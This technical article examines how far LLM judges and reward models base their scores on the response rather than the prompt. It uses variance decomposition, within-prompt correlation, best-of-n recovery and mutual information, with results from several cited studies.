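# Measuring how much AI judges and reward models use the response they grade

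## What a grader sees and what it means to use the response

People ask chat models for many things that have no single right answer, such as an explanation of a diagnosis or a draft of a letter. A program can't check these responses the way it checks a sum, and paying people to read them all is slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the grading to other models. A grader is any model that scores or ranks another model's response. Graders' scores now affect which models lead public rankings and which behaviour training strengthens.

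The usual test of a grader is whether its scores agree with human ratings, and many graders do well on it. But a score can be close to the human rating even if it depends on the question's difficulty or the answer's length. Finding out what a score depends on requires other methods, which start by listing the grader's inputs.

### Three common graders

A reward model is a network trained on human ratings or preferences to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers start with a decoder-only transformer, the architecture of most chat models, which processes text from left to right in small pieces called tokens. They feed in the prompt followed by the response, use the output at the last token as the score, and discard the earlier outputs. In an ordinary reward model that Nikulkov built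 on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the output at the final token picked the better of two responses 90.3% of the time. The output halfway through did so 52.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the last step. At the end of the text, the network has a long vector of numbers computed from the prompt and response together. A "linear head" multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products to produce one scalar. Nothing in the design forces that scalar to depend on the information that came from the response.

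An LLM judge is a language model given written instructions to score a response or choose between responses. Its prompt typically contains the user's query, one or more candidate responses and the grading criteria (Sun, Lin and colleagues, *JudgeStealer*, 2026). In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response at a time. For example, a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for reasoning followed by an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Sun and colleagues also describe listwise grading, in which the judge ranks a whole set. The format matters because coarse scales produce ties. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, about half of the pointwise judgments on a 1-to-5 scale gave both candidates the same score.

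A judge's criteria come with each request, so one model can serve many tasks, but its grades are somewhat sensitive to wording and to the order of the responses. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually offers no explanation. The two kinds of grader can overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of the response and then derive a score from the critique.

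The third common grader is a judge that also receives a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave each judge a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, along with a model's answer and the verified answer, and asked whether the model's answer was correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Judges can also give partial credit, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where they grade a student's mathematical solution against a rubric and a reference. The reference supplies knowledge that the judge may lack and, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), discourages a preference for verbose answers. It also turns much of the judge's work into comparison and adds another text that the score can depend on.

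### Where the scores go

Benchmarks for open-ended chat, such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, use LLM judges to rank models. Reward models are used more during a model's development. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes one common use, rejection sampling, in which a developer samples many responses to existing prompts, ranks them with a reward model and keeps the best as training data.

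Best-of-n selection applies the same idea when a user is waiting, without changing the model. The model writes $n$ responses to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning it does. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes responses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as

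$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ produces for it, $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The KL term measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Nikulkov calls this the main application of reward models. LLM judges can fill the same role. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge's scores on expert-written criteria, about seven per prompt, served as the reward for 50 training steps. The judging cost roughly $12.

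These uses differ in whether they compare scores across prompts. Best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning in effect does the same, because a bonus that depends only on the prompt raises every policy's average reward by the same amount and so doesn't change which policy is best. But a developer who keeps every response scoring above a fixed threshold is comparing scores across prompts, and such a bonus will then fill the training set with answers to the prompts the grader scores generously.

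### How a reward model learns its scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. Human raters, or sometimes an LLM judge, see two responses to one prompt and mark one as better. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

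The dataset $D$ consists of triples: a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^{+}$ and the rejected response $y^{-}$. The reward model's score is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the trainable weights. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that raters prefer $y^{+}$. If the scores are equal, that probability is one half and the pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The contribution is 0.13 if $y^{+}$ scores 2 points higher than $y^{-}$, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

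The alternative is to learn from ratings of single responses, with a regression loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,s)\sim D}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2\Big]$$

Each item in $D$ is now a prompt, one response and the human rating $s$ of that response, and the loss on each item is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. Zhang and colleagues use a version with several ratings per response, for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The formula above is for a single attribute.

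On a standard leaderboard the choice hardly shows. The best model of each type in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reached 92.7 (regression) and 93.0 (Bradley–Terry) on the benchmark RewardBench. The two losses treat the prompt very differently, however. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley–Terry score changes nothing. The proof is one line. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

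$$r'(x,y^{+}) - r'(x,y^{-}) = r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}),$$

because $c(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. A Bradley–Terry model may therefore mark one prompt's responses around 10 and another's around −3 without any evidence from the training data that either level is right. A model that ignored the response altogether would sit at a loss of 0.69, the same as coin-flipping. The regression loss has no such indifference. It pays the model for learning which prompts tend to get good ratings, even if the model learns nothing else.

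### What a score can depend on

A grader's input includes the prompt. The grader's prompt prior is its expected score given the prompt alone. Having one is reasonable, because some requests get worse answers on average than others. Proofs of obscure theorems, for example, tend to be worse than pasta recipes, so a grader can justifiably start lower on a request for a proof. The prior becomes a problem when the response fails to move the score away from it.

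A response also has surface features, such as length, formatting and tone, which can change while the content stays the same. A grader's dependence on these can also be legitimate, since adding a caveat takes words. Zhao gives the example of a rater comparing two answers to a medical question, who prefers the more cautious answer, which acknowledges uncertainty, to a shorter one that omits a critical warning. The preferred answer is both longer and more careful, and the label doesn't record which property decided the preference. A reward model that learns "longer is better" therefore fits this pair as well as one that learns to look for the warning. Correcting it would take many other pairs in which the longer answer is not the more careful one, and the dataset may not have them.

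Most people take a score to measure a response's content, meaning what it says and whether it answers the prompt correctly and usefully. Content is harder to separate from surface than the definitions suggest. *CodeJudgeBench* found that judges were significantly worse at picking the correct program after the experimenters removed the comments from the code. Comments don't affect what a program does when it runs, so the judges were relying on something other than its behaviour. But comments can also explain intricate code to a human or AI reader, so some of that reliance may be sensible.

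The last source is everything else in the input: the instructions, the rating scale, the order of two candidates, a reference answer, a label naming the model that wrote the response. A reference or a rubric should affect the score, but the name of the model should not. The pairwise prompt of MT-Bench, an early and much-copied judge benchmark, instructs the judge to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which its designers had reason to worry about. Lambert (2025) reprints the prompt in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Less conspicuous parts of the input also matter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences and found that changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a common seven-point scale.

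A grader uses the response if replacing the response changes the score when the rest of the input is held fixed. Using the content is a stronger condition, because the score must change when what the response says gets better or worse while its length, layout and tone stay the same.

### A judge that never reads the response

A small example shows why agreement with human ratings cannot settle either claim. Two prompts each have one long and one short response. Prompt A is easy and prompt B is hard, so human ratings are lower for B. One judge looks only at the prompt, and another looks only at the response's length.

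| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Prompt-only judge | Length-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A | short | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | long | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | short | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three columns of scores average 3. The human ratings deviate from that average by 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the prompt-only judge's scores by 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the deviations row by row and adding them up gives 4. The squared deviations sum to 8 for the humans and 4 for the judge, so the correlation is

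$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{8 \times 4}} \approx 0.71.$$

This judge cannot choose between any two responses to the same prompt, even though it correlates with human ratings at 0.71, which would satisfy many evaluators. In best-of-2 selection it has to pick at random, so the user gets responses with an average human rating of 3, when perfect selection would give 4. The judge still looks partly successful under the regression loss, because its mean squared error is 1, compared with 2 for a judge that gives every response a 3. Its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69, the same as chance.

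The length-only judge has deviations of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Its correlation with the humans is also 0.71, and its squared error is also 1. But it picks the better response for both prompts, so best-of-2 selection with it reaches the full 4. Headline agreement therefore doesn't distinguish this judge, which is perfect at selection, from the other, which is useless for it.

Real graders fall between these extremes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation with the reference labels of 0.47 overall, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Variance decomposition can break this gap into its components.

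An evaluator can detect a prompt-only judge by comparing responses to the same prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this with the standard pairwise measure, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same response as the human annotators. A prompt-only judge scores 50% on this measure. Scores from same-prompt comparisons can also predict how well a reward model works in practice. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark from sets of four responses to one prompt, and across 113 reward models the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model did at best-of-16 selection.

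The length-only judge gets a perfect score on that test. Its scores on these four responses match those of a judge that reads every word and prefers the long answers because they are correct, so no statistic computed from the table can distinguish the two judges. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change something, for instance by padding the short answer to A with filler and grading it again. If its mark rises from 2 to 4, the judge was measuring length. Extreme versions of this test use responses with no content at all, which some graders mark highly.

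## How much of a score is set by the prompt

An evaluator who has several scored responses to each prompt can split every score into the prompt's average score and the response's deviation from that average. Only the deviation helps in choosing between two answers to the same question. The evaluator can then measure how much of a grader's agreement with human ratings comes from each part.

### Two sources of agreement

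Let $S_{x,i}$ be the grader's score for response $i$ to prompt $x$, and let $O_{x,i}$ be the reference label for the same response, usually a human rating. Write

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the mean over the prompt's responses and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is the residual. Squaring a score's distance from the overall mean produces a cross term, the prompt mean's distance multiplied by the residual. The residuals for each prompt add up to zero, so the cross term averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

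$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu^S) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon^S).$$

The between-prompt share is the fraction that comes from the prompt means, $B_S = \mathrm{Var}(\mu^S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The same argument applied to the product of score and label gives the law of total covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O).$$

The within-prompt correlation, $r_w$, is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the two sets of prompt means. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations turns it into the ordinary correlation that most evaluators report:

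$$r = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}\; r_w.$$

In the two-prompt example above, the human ratings have prompt means of 4 and 2. The variance of those means is 1 and the total variance is 2, so the humans' share is 50%. The prompt-only judge's share is 100% and the length-only judge's is 0%. Both judges correlate with the humans at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, but this correlation comes entirely from the first term for the prompt-only judge and entirely from the second for the length-only judge.

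The raw calculation overstates the prompt's share when each prompt has only a few responses. With two responses per prompt, it gives a share of about 50% even if the prompt has no effect, because the prompt means still differ by chance. The usual correction is the intraclass correlation, which subtracts the variation expected from chance alone. This estimate can be slightly below zero when prompts make no difference.

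### A judge that agreed mostly about prompts

Landesberg's benchmark, where the correlation was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts, illustrates the identity well. Its 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chat models. Llama models wrote four responses to each prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote two, the same model with different standing instructions wrote the third, and a 405-billion-parameter model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and each response also had a reference label between 0 and 1. Prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores.

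Differences between prompts also accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels. By this measure, GPT-5's scores depended slightly less on the prompt than the labels did, so their high prompt share was not the problem. By the identity, agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about responses contributes about 0.06. If GPT-5's residuals had been random numbers with the same spread, its correlation would still have been 0.41.

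The same arithmetic shows that two judges can have the same overall correlation but very different within-prompt correlations. If both have a share of 74% and an overall correlation of 0.47 with these labels, one could have a within-prompt correlation of 0 and the other a perfect 1. The first judge's prompt means would have to correlate with the labels' prompt means at 0.61, and the second's at 0.32. Landesberg proves more generally that an overall correlation places no limit on how well or badly a judge selects.

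To measure selection directly, Landesberg uses the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $\bar O$ is the average label of the responses selected by the judge, at random, or by highest label. GPT-5's recovery in best-of-4 selection was 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

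A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should give a recovery between 20% and 30%. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge's score is $\rho$ times the quality plus independent normal noise, scaled so that the score is also standard normal. A response with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The highest of $n$ scores is on average as large as the highest of $n$ qualities, so picking the response with the top score gives, on average, a fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain. Recovery therefore equals the within-prompt correlation and doesn't depend on the overall correlation. The results of Landesberg's smaller test, of five judges on 500 prompts, are close to this rule.

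| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These judges are now old, and the better ones in the table could already be used to select responses. But all five show a gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations, and its size depends on the data as well as the judge. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, all labelled right or wrong, only 30% of the label variance was between prompts. The overall correlation there was 0.38, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

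Overall correlation and recovery also depend on which candidates are compared. Landesberg had a fifth response to each Chatbot Arena prompt that was written to be bad. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious responses apart. In a pilot, all four candidates were instead samples from one model, as they usually are in best-of-n selection. GPT-4.1-mini's overall correlation was 0.70 and its recovery was 2.2%, but the recovery figure is very rough because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

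### Ties, and what pairwise judging recovered

GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on its 100-point scale. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs answering the same prompt, while the labels tied in 16.1%. In 99% of cases the highest-scoring response shared its score with another, which matters for selection because a tie forces a random pick. If a judge gives the same score to four responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the selected response is worth 0.74 on average.

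In Landesberg's simulation, which held the judge's noise fixed, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. I expect larger losses to come from where the scores fall on the scale. Most of the variation in scores is between prompts, so responses to the same prompt share a few neighbouring values.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which was better, allowing ties. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery, now measured for best-of-2 selection, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 7,000 include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, which make both figures look better. The 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although their labels differed are more informative. When asked to compare the responses in these pairs, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3%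 for pairs with similar labels to 94.1% for pairs with very different labels. So GPT-5 could detect many differences that did not show up in its separate scores.

The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test, in which judges compared all six pairs among four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 prompts was 12.3%, against 26.2% from pointwise scores. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts was 68.6%, against 79.8% from pointwise scores. The 79.8% is so far above the main benchmark's 21.0% that the two settings can hardly be comparable, but with both judges the pairwise method used more than twice as many tokens and selected worse responses. Pairwise judging can bring out information that pointwise scores lose, but not reliably enough to be used without a check.

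Recalibrating the scores does not fix this. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve from each of the five judges' scores to the labels, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. An increasing curve never changes which of two unequal scores is higher, so it can improve the reported agreement without improving any choice.

### An offset that no comparison can detect

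The between-prompt share has a further weakness for reward models that learn from pairs. By Zhao's proof above, replacing a reward $r(x,y)$ with $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The same cancellation means that $r'(x,y_1) > r'(x,y_2)$ exactly when $r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2)$, so every within-prompt ranking stays the same too. The offset also raises the prompt's mean by $c(x)$, so the residual is

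$$r(x,y) + c(x) - \big(\mu_x + c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - \mu_x = \varepsilon_{x,y},$$

as before. Best-of-n choices, pairwise accuracy and within-prompt correlation are all untouched. The between-prompt share, however, becomes

$$B' = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu + c)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu + c) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

Choosing $c = -\mu$ brings the share to zero. Choosing $c = (k-1)\mu$ multiplies every prompt mean by $k$, and the share approaches 1 as $k$ grows. For a grader with a 74% share, like GPT-5 above, the share would rise to 92% if its prompt means were twice as far apart and fall to 42% if they were half as far apart. Adding 10 points to both of the length-only judge's scores for prompt A raises its share from 0% to 96%, but it still picks the better response every time.

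*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) derives this effect on the share and shows how a regression loss constrains the offset. For each prompt, the loss contains the term $(\mu_x + c(x) - \mu^O_x)^2$, so training pulls the prompt's mean score towards its mean rating.

Even with the offsets settled, the share depends on the scale. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge, its share was 0.32 with its original ratings and 0.46 after they replaced the ratings with ranks, even though the order of the responses stayed the same.

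### Graders against human raters on the same responses

The share of a score set by the prompt is more informative when compared with the same share in human ratings of the same responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made this comparison on two public sets of helpfulness ratings, which use a scale of 0 to 4. From HelpSteer they used 378 prompts with four responses each, and one person had rated each response. From HelpSteer2 they used 519 prompts with two responses each, and each rating combined three people's marks.

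On HelpSteer, the prompt's share of the score was 0.26 for humans and 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen open graders, which included both reward models and judges. On HelpSteer2, it was −0.01 for humans, effectively zero, and 0.34 to 0.64 for the study's six main reward models. Two recent closed judges fell within the model ranges on both datasets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had shares of 0.60 on HelpSteer and 0.46 on HelpSteer2, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.55 and 0.50.

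The HelpSteer gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a single rater's inconsistency adds variance within prompts and so lowers the human share. Correcting for this gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rater is assumed to be, and the top of that range is well within the graders' range. The same correction can't close the gap on HelpSteer2, where the human share is about zero, because dividing it by the raters' reliability still gives about zero. But HelpSteer2's raters judged the two responses one after the other, which may have led them to mark each response relative to the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate this effect from other differences between the two datasets, such as who the raters were and where the responses came from. HelpSteer2's raters could produce a high share where one was due, since their marks for the complexity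 of the same responses had a share of 0.63.

If graders' scores cluster by prompt more than human ratings do, the obvious possible cause is a prompt prior. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with three substitutions. They replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." They kept the real prompts but replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." They also paired each real response with four randomly chosen wrong prompts. The table shows the results on HelpSteer2 for the six reward models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

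| Reward model | Learned from | Share, real prompt | Share, generic prompt | Correlation of the fixed reply's scores with prompt means | Fall in score under a wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 3.16 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 3.60 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 3.65 |
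| URM | ratings | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 3.25 |
| DPA | ratings | 0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 3.37 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the model's normal scores.

The most surprising result is that the shares remained high when a generic prompt replaced the real one, and URM's rose. For the two Claude judges, the change was under 0.06 on both datasets. The real prompt was not in the graders' input, so the scores must cluster by prompt because of the responses. Answers to one question share a topic and often a format, and a grader may score some topics and formats higher than others. Adjusting for response length lowered the six models' shares by at most 0.05, so length explains little of the clustering.

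The prompt did affect the average scores. On HelpSteer, the graders' mean scores for each prompt correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 when the graders saw the real prompt, and at −0.03 to 0.15 when they saw the generic one. With the generic prompt, average scores still differed between prompts by a similar amount, but the differences no longer tracked human opinion, so two equal shares can have different causes.

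The fixed reply, a polite promise to help, comes closest to measuring a prior because only the prompt varies. If a grader's scores came largely from the prompt, prompts where the fixed reply scored high would also be those where real responses scored high. The correlation between the two scores was at most 0.40, and for DPA it was negative. This suggests that the scores don't come largely from the prompt, but it isn't decisive. A promise to help is a worse reply to some prompts than to others, so its score may reflect that mismatch instead of what the grader would give a typical response.

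In the wrong-prompt test, all six models' scores depended on how well the response fit the prompt. Pairing a response with a random prompt lowered its score by 3 standard deviations or more in five of the models. The response scored higher with the right prompt than with any of four wrong ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Random prompts are an easy test, but scores also fell by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations when the substitute was a related request on the same subject. A model with a share above one half can therefore still be using the response.

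### What the prompt means are worth

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their main experiments around a use in which prompt means do matter, where a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. They kept the top 30% of the 1,512 HelpSteer responses by score and calculated the average human rating of the kept set. Random selection gave an average of 2.83, selection by the human ratings themselves gave 3.73, and selection by the six reward models gave 3.20 to 3.33.

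The experimenters then tried to remove the prompt's contribution. Two small language models wrote twelve extra responses to each prompt, the grader scored them, and the experimenters subtracted the average of those twelve scores from each candidate's score. All candidates for a prompt lose the same amount, so their ranking can't change, but the average rating of the kept set fell for all six graders, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork V2 had the largest drop, which removed about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Half of its selection changed, and responses with an average rating of 2.65 replaced responses averaging 3.31. The average fell by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

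The subtraction mostly worked in the same direction on other criteria. It lowered the kept set's pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points when human ratings were replaced with an automatic check of whether responses followed precise instructions. On news summaries, scored by how much of the required content they covered, it made the kept set worse for five models and very slightly better for ArmoRM.

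Skywork V2 was trained only on pairs of answers, so its loss didn't constrain its prompt levels, yet those levels were the most useful of the six. Evidently, prompt levels aren't necessarily random when the loss doesn't constrain them. A likely reason is that the same network scores every answer, so an error it learns to recognize in one pair also lowers the scores of answers to other prompts when they make the same kind of error.

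Human ratings in HelpSteer differ by prompt, so a model's average score for a prompt can help predict them. Results were mixed on HelpSteer2, where ratings do not differ by prompt. Subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised the correlation with human ratings for four of the six models, whereas the equivalent step on HelpSteer lowered it for all six. The average rating of the kept set still fell by between 0.01 and 0.24 points. Part of that loss may be noise, since one other response gives a poor estimate of a prompt's average score.

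Training experiments give cleaner evidence that prompt levels can carry real information. For a group of responses to one prompt, the regression loss is the sum of an error in the residuals and a mean term, the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models with the correct mean ratings, with the means shuffled among prompts, and without the mean term. On 1,123 unseen HelpSteer prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with correct means kept a set of responses rated 3.35 on average, while the other two each kept a set rated 3.23. The model without the mean term ranked responses within a prompt best, choosing correctly in 76.1% of pairs against 75.3% for the model with correct means, so choosing between them by pairwise accuracy would have meant using the worse model for pooled selection.

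Bradley–Terry training did worse still in a companion experiment on HelpSteer2's preference pairs. The model trained this way kept a set that averaged 0.18 points lower than the set kept by the model trained on correct means, though its pairwise accuracy was only about a percentage point lower. It is not known how much these differences matter for a model trained on the kept data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on sets chosen with and without the subtraction, and two judges showed no clear preference between the results. Those judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two answers changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

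### Training a reward model to estimate its own offset

Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the free offset as a fault to correct. They argue that a network that reads the prompt and response together will learn an offset for the prompt combined with the usual format of its responses, not for the prompt alone. If every request for a technical article in the training data is paired with technical articles, the bonus for such requests can become a bonus for anything written like a technical article. In their example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scores a technical article (−3.01) above an actual advertisement (−3.15).

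Their method adds a second output at the last token of the prompt and trains it to predict the average score for that prompt. An extra penalty pulls the scores of both responses towards the prediction, and the developer subtracts the prediction from the reward before using it in reinforcement learning. With this method, the advertisement scored higher than the other response, at −4.19 against −5.76. Subtracting the prediction can't have reversed the ranking, because the prediction depends only on the prompt and is the same for both responses. The extra penalty must have changed what the reward model learned.

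The method's benefits were uneven. After reinforcement learning, a Llama 2 model improved from 29.5 to 31.6 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but fell from 3.09 to 2.98 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. Wang and colleagues got better results by combining the method with a correction for length.

### When a high share is a fault

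A grader's prompt means are useful if they predict human ratings of responses it has not scored. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by splitting each HelpSteer prompt's four responses in half. A grader's mean score on one half correlated with the mean human rating of the other half at 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the graders captured much of the difference between prompts that this test could detect. Subtracting the prompt means would discard that information. On HelpSteer2 the same correlations were within 0.08 of zero, so a developer could not use a share of 0.5 there to tell which prompts have better answers.

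A share of that second kind may reflect an arbitrary offset, particularly in a model trained only on pairs. Such an offset does harm when a developer applies a fixed cut-off to the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of the six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the responses for five of the models. The human ratings in HelpSteer2 might justify keeping somewhat more, but a developer who expected the cut-off to work the same way on new prompts would have kept far more data than expected.

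A high share is evidence of a prompt prior only if the prompt moves the score by itself. Of the six, Tulu 3 comes closest to showing this. It had the highest share on HelpSteer2 and the strongest link between the fixed reply's scores and the real ones, and its scores fell by far the least under a wrong prompt. But the responses it grades still move its scores away from any prompt prior it has, since it gave the right prompt the highest score in 88% of cases and ordered HelpSteer2's response pairs as the raters did 73% of the time.

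## What mutual information can and cannot show

The between-prompt share depends on the distances between scores on a scale, which is why it changed when ranks replaced one judge's ratings. Mutual information avoids this problem because it depends on how often each score occurs, not on those distances. It also works for verdicts such as "the first response is better", which have no numerical scale. However, the most obvious quantity to compute shows only that scores vary, not how much the grader uses the response. A more useful one also requires human ratings.

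### Entropy and the chain rule

Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the response and $S$ the score. The entropy of the score measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing the prompt or the response:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A score that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits, a score with two equally common values has 1 bit, and a score with four equally common values has 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(S\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the score that remains for someone who knows the prompt. To calculate it, an evaluator finds the entropy of the scores for each prompt and averages the results.

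Mutual information is a drop in uncertainty:

$$I(S;X) = H(S) - H(S\mid X), \qquad I(S;Y\mid X) = H(S\mid X) - H(S\mid X,Y).$$

The first quantity is what the prompt reveals about the score. The second is a conditional mutual information, and it is what the response adds for someone who already knows the prompt. Adding the two equations cancels $H(S\mid X)$ and gives the chain rule:

$$I(S;X,Y) = I(S;X) + I(S;Y\mid X).$$

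The chain rule divides a score's information between prompt and response much as the law of total variance divides its variance. In the earlier example, with two prompts and a long and a short response to each, the division looks like this:

| Scores | Total bits | From the prompt | From the response, given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prompt-only judge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
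| Length-only judge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column has an advantage over the between-prompt share because the free offset of a Bradley–Terry model does not change $I(S;Y\mid X)$. The offset adds the same constant to every score for a prompt, so scores that differed before still differ.

### Why the response term measures only variation

A reward model gives the same score every time it receives the same input. Someone who knows both the prompt and the response has no uncertainty left about the score, so $H(S\mid X,Y) = 0$ and

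$$I(S;Y\mid X) = H(S\mid X).$$

The right-hand side measures only how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a program hashes each response to a whole number from 1 to 10, so that identical text always gets the same score. If all ten scores are equally common, they provide $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information about the response, the maximum on a ten-point scale. Scores from a careful judge that gives most responses a 7 or an 8 provide about 1 bit.

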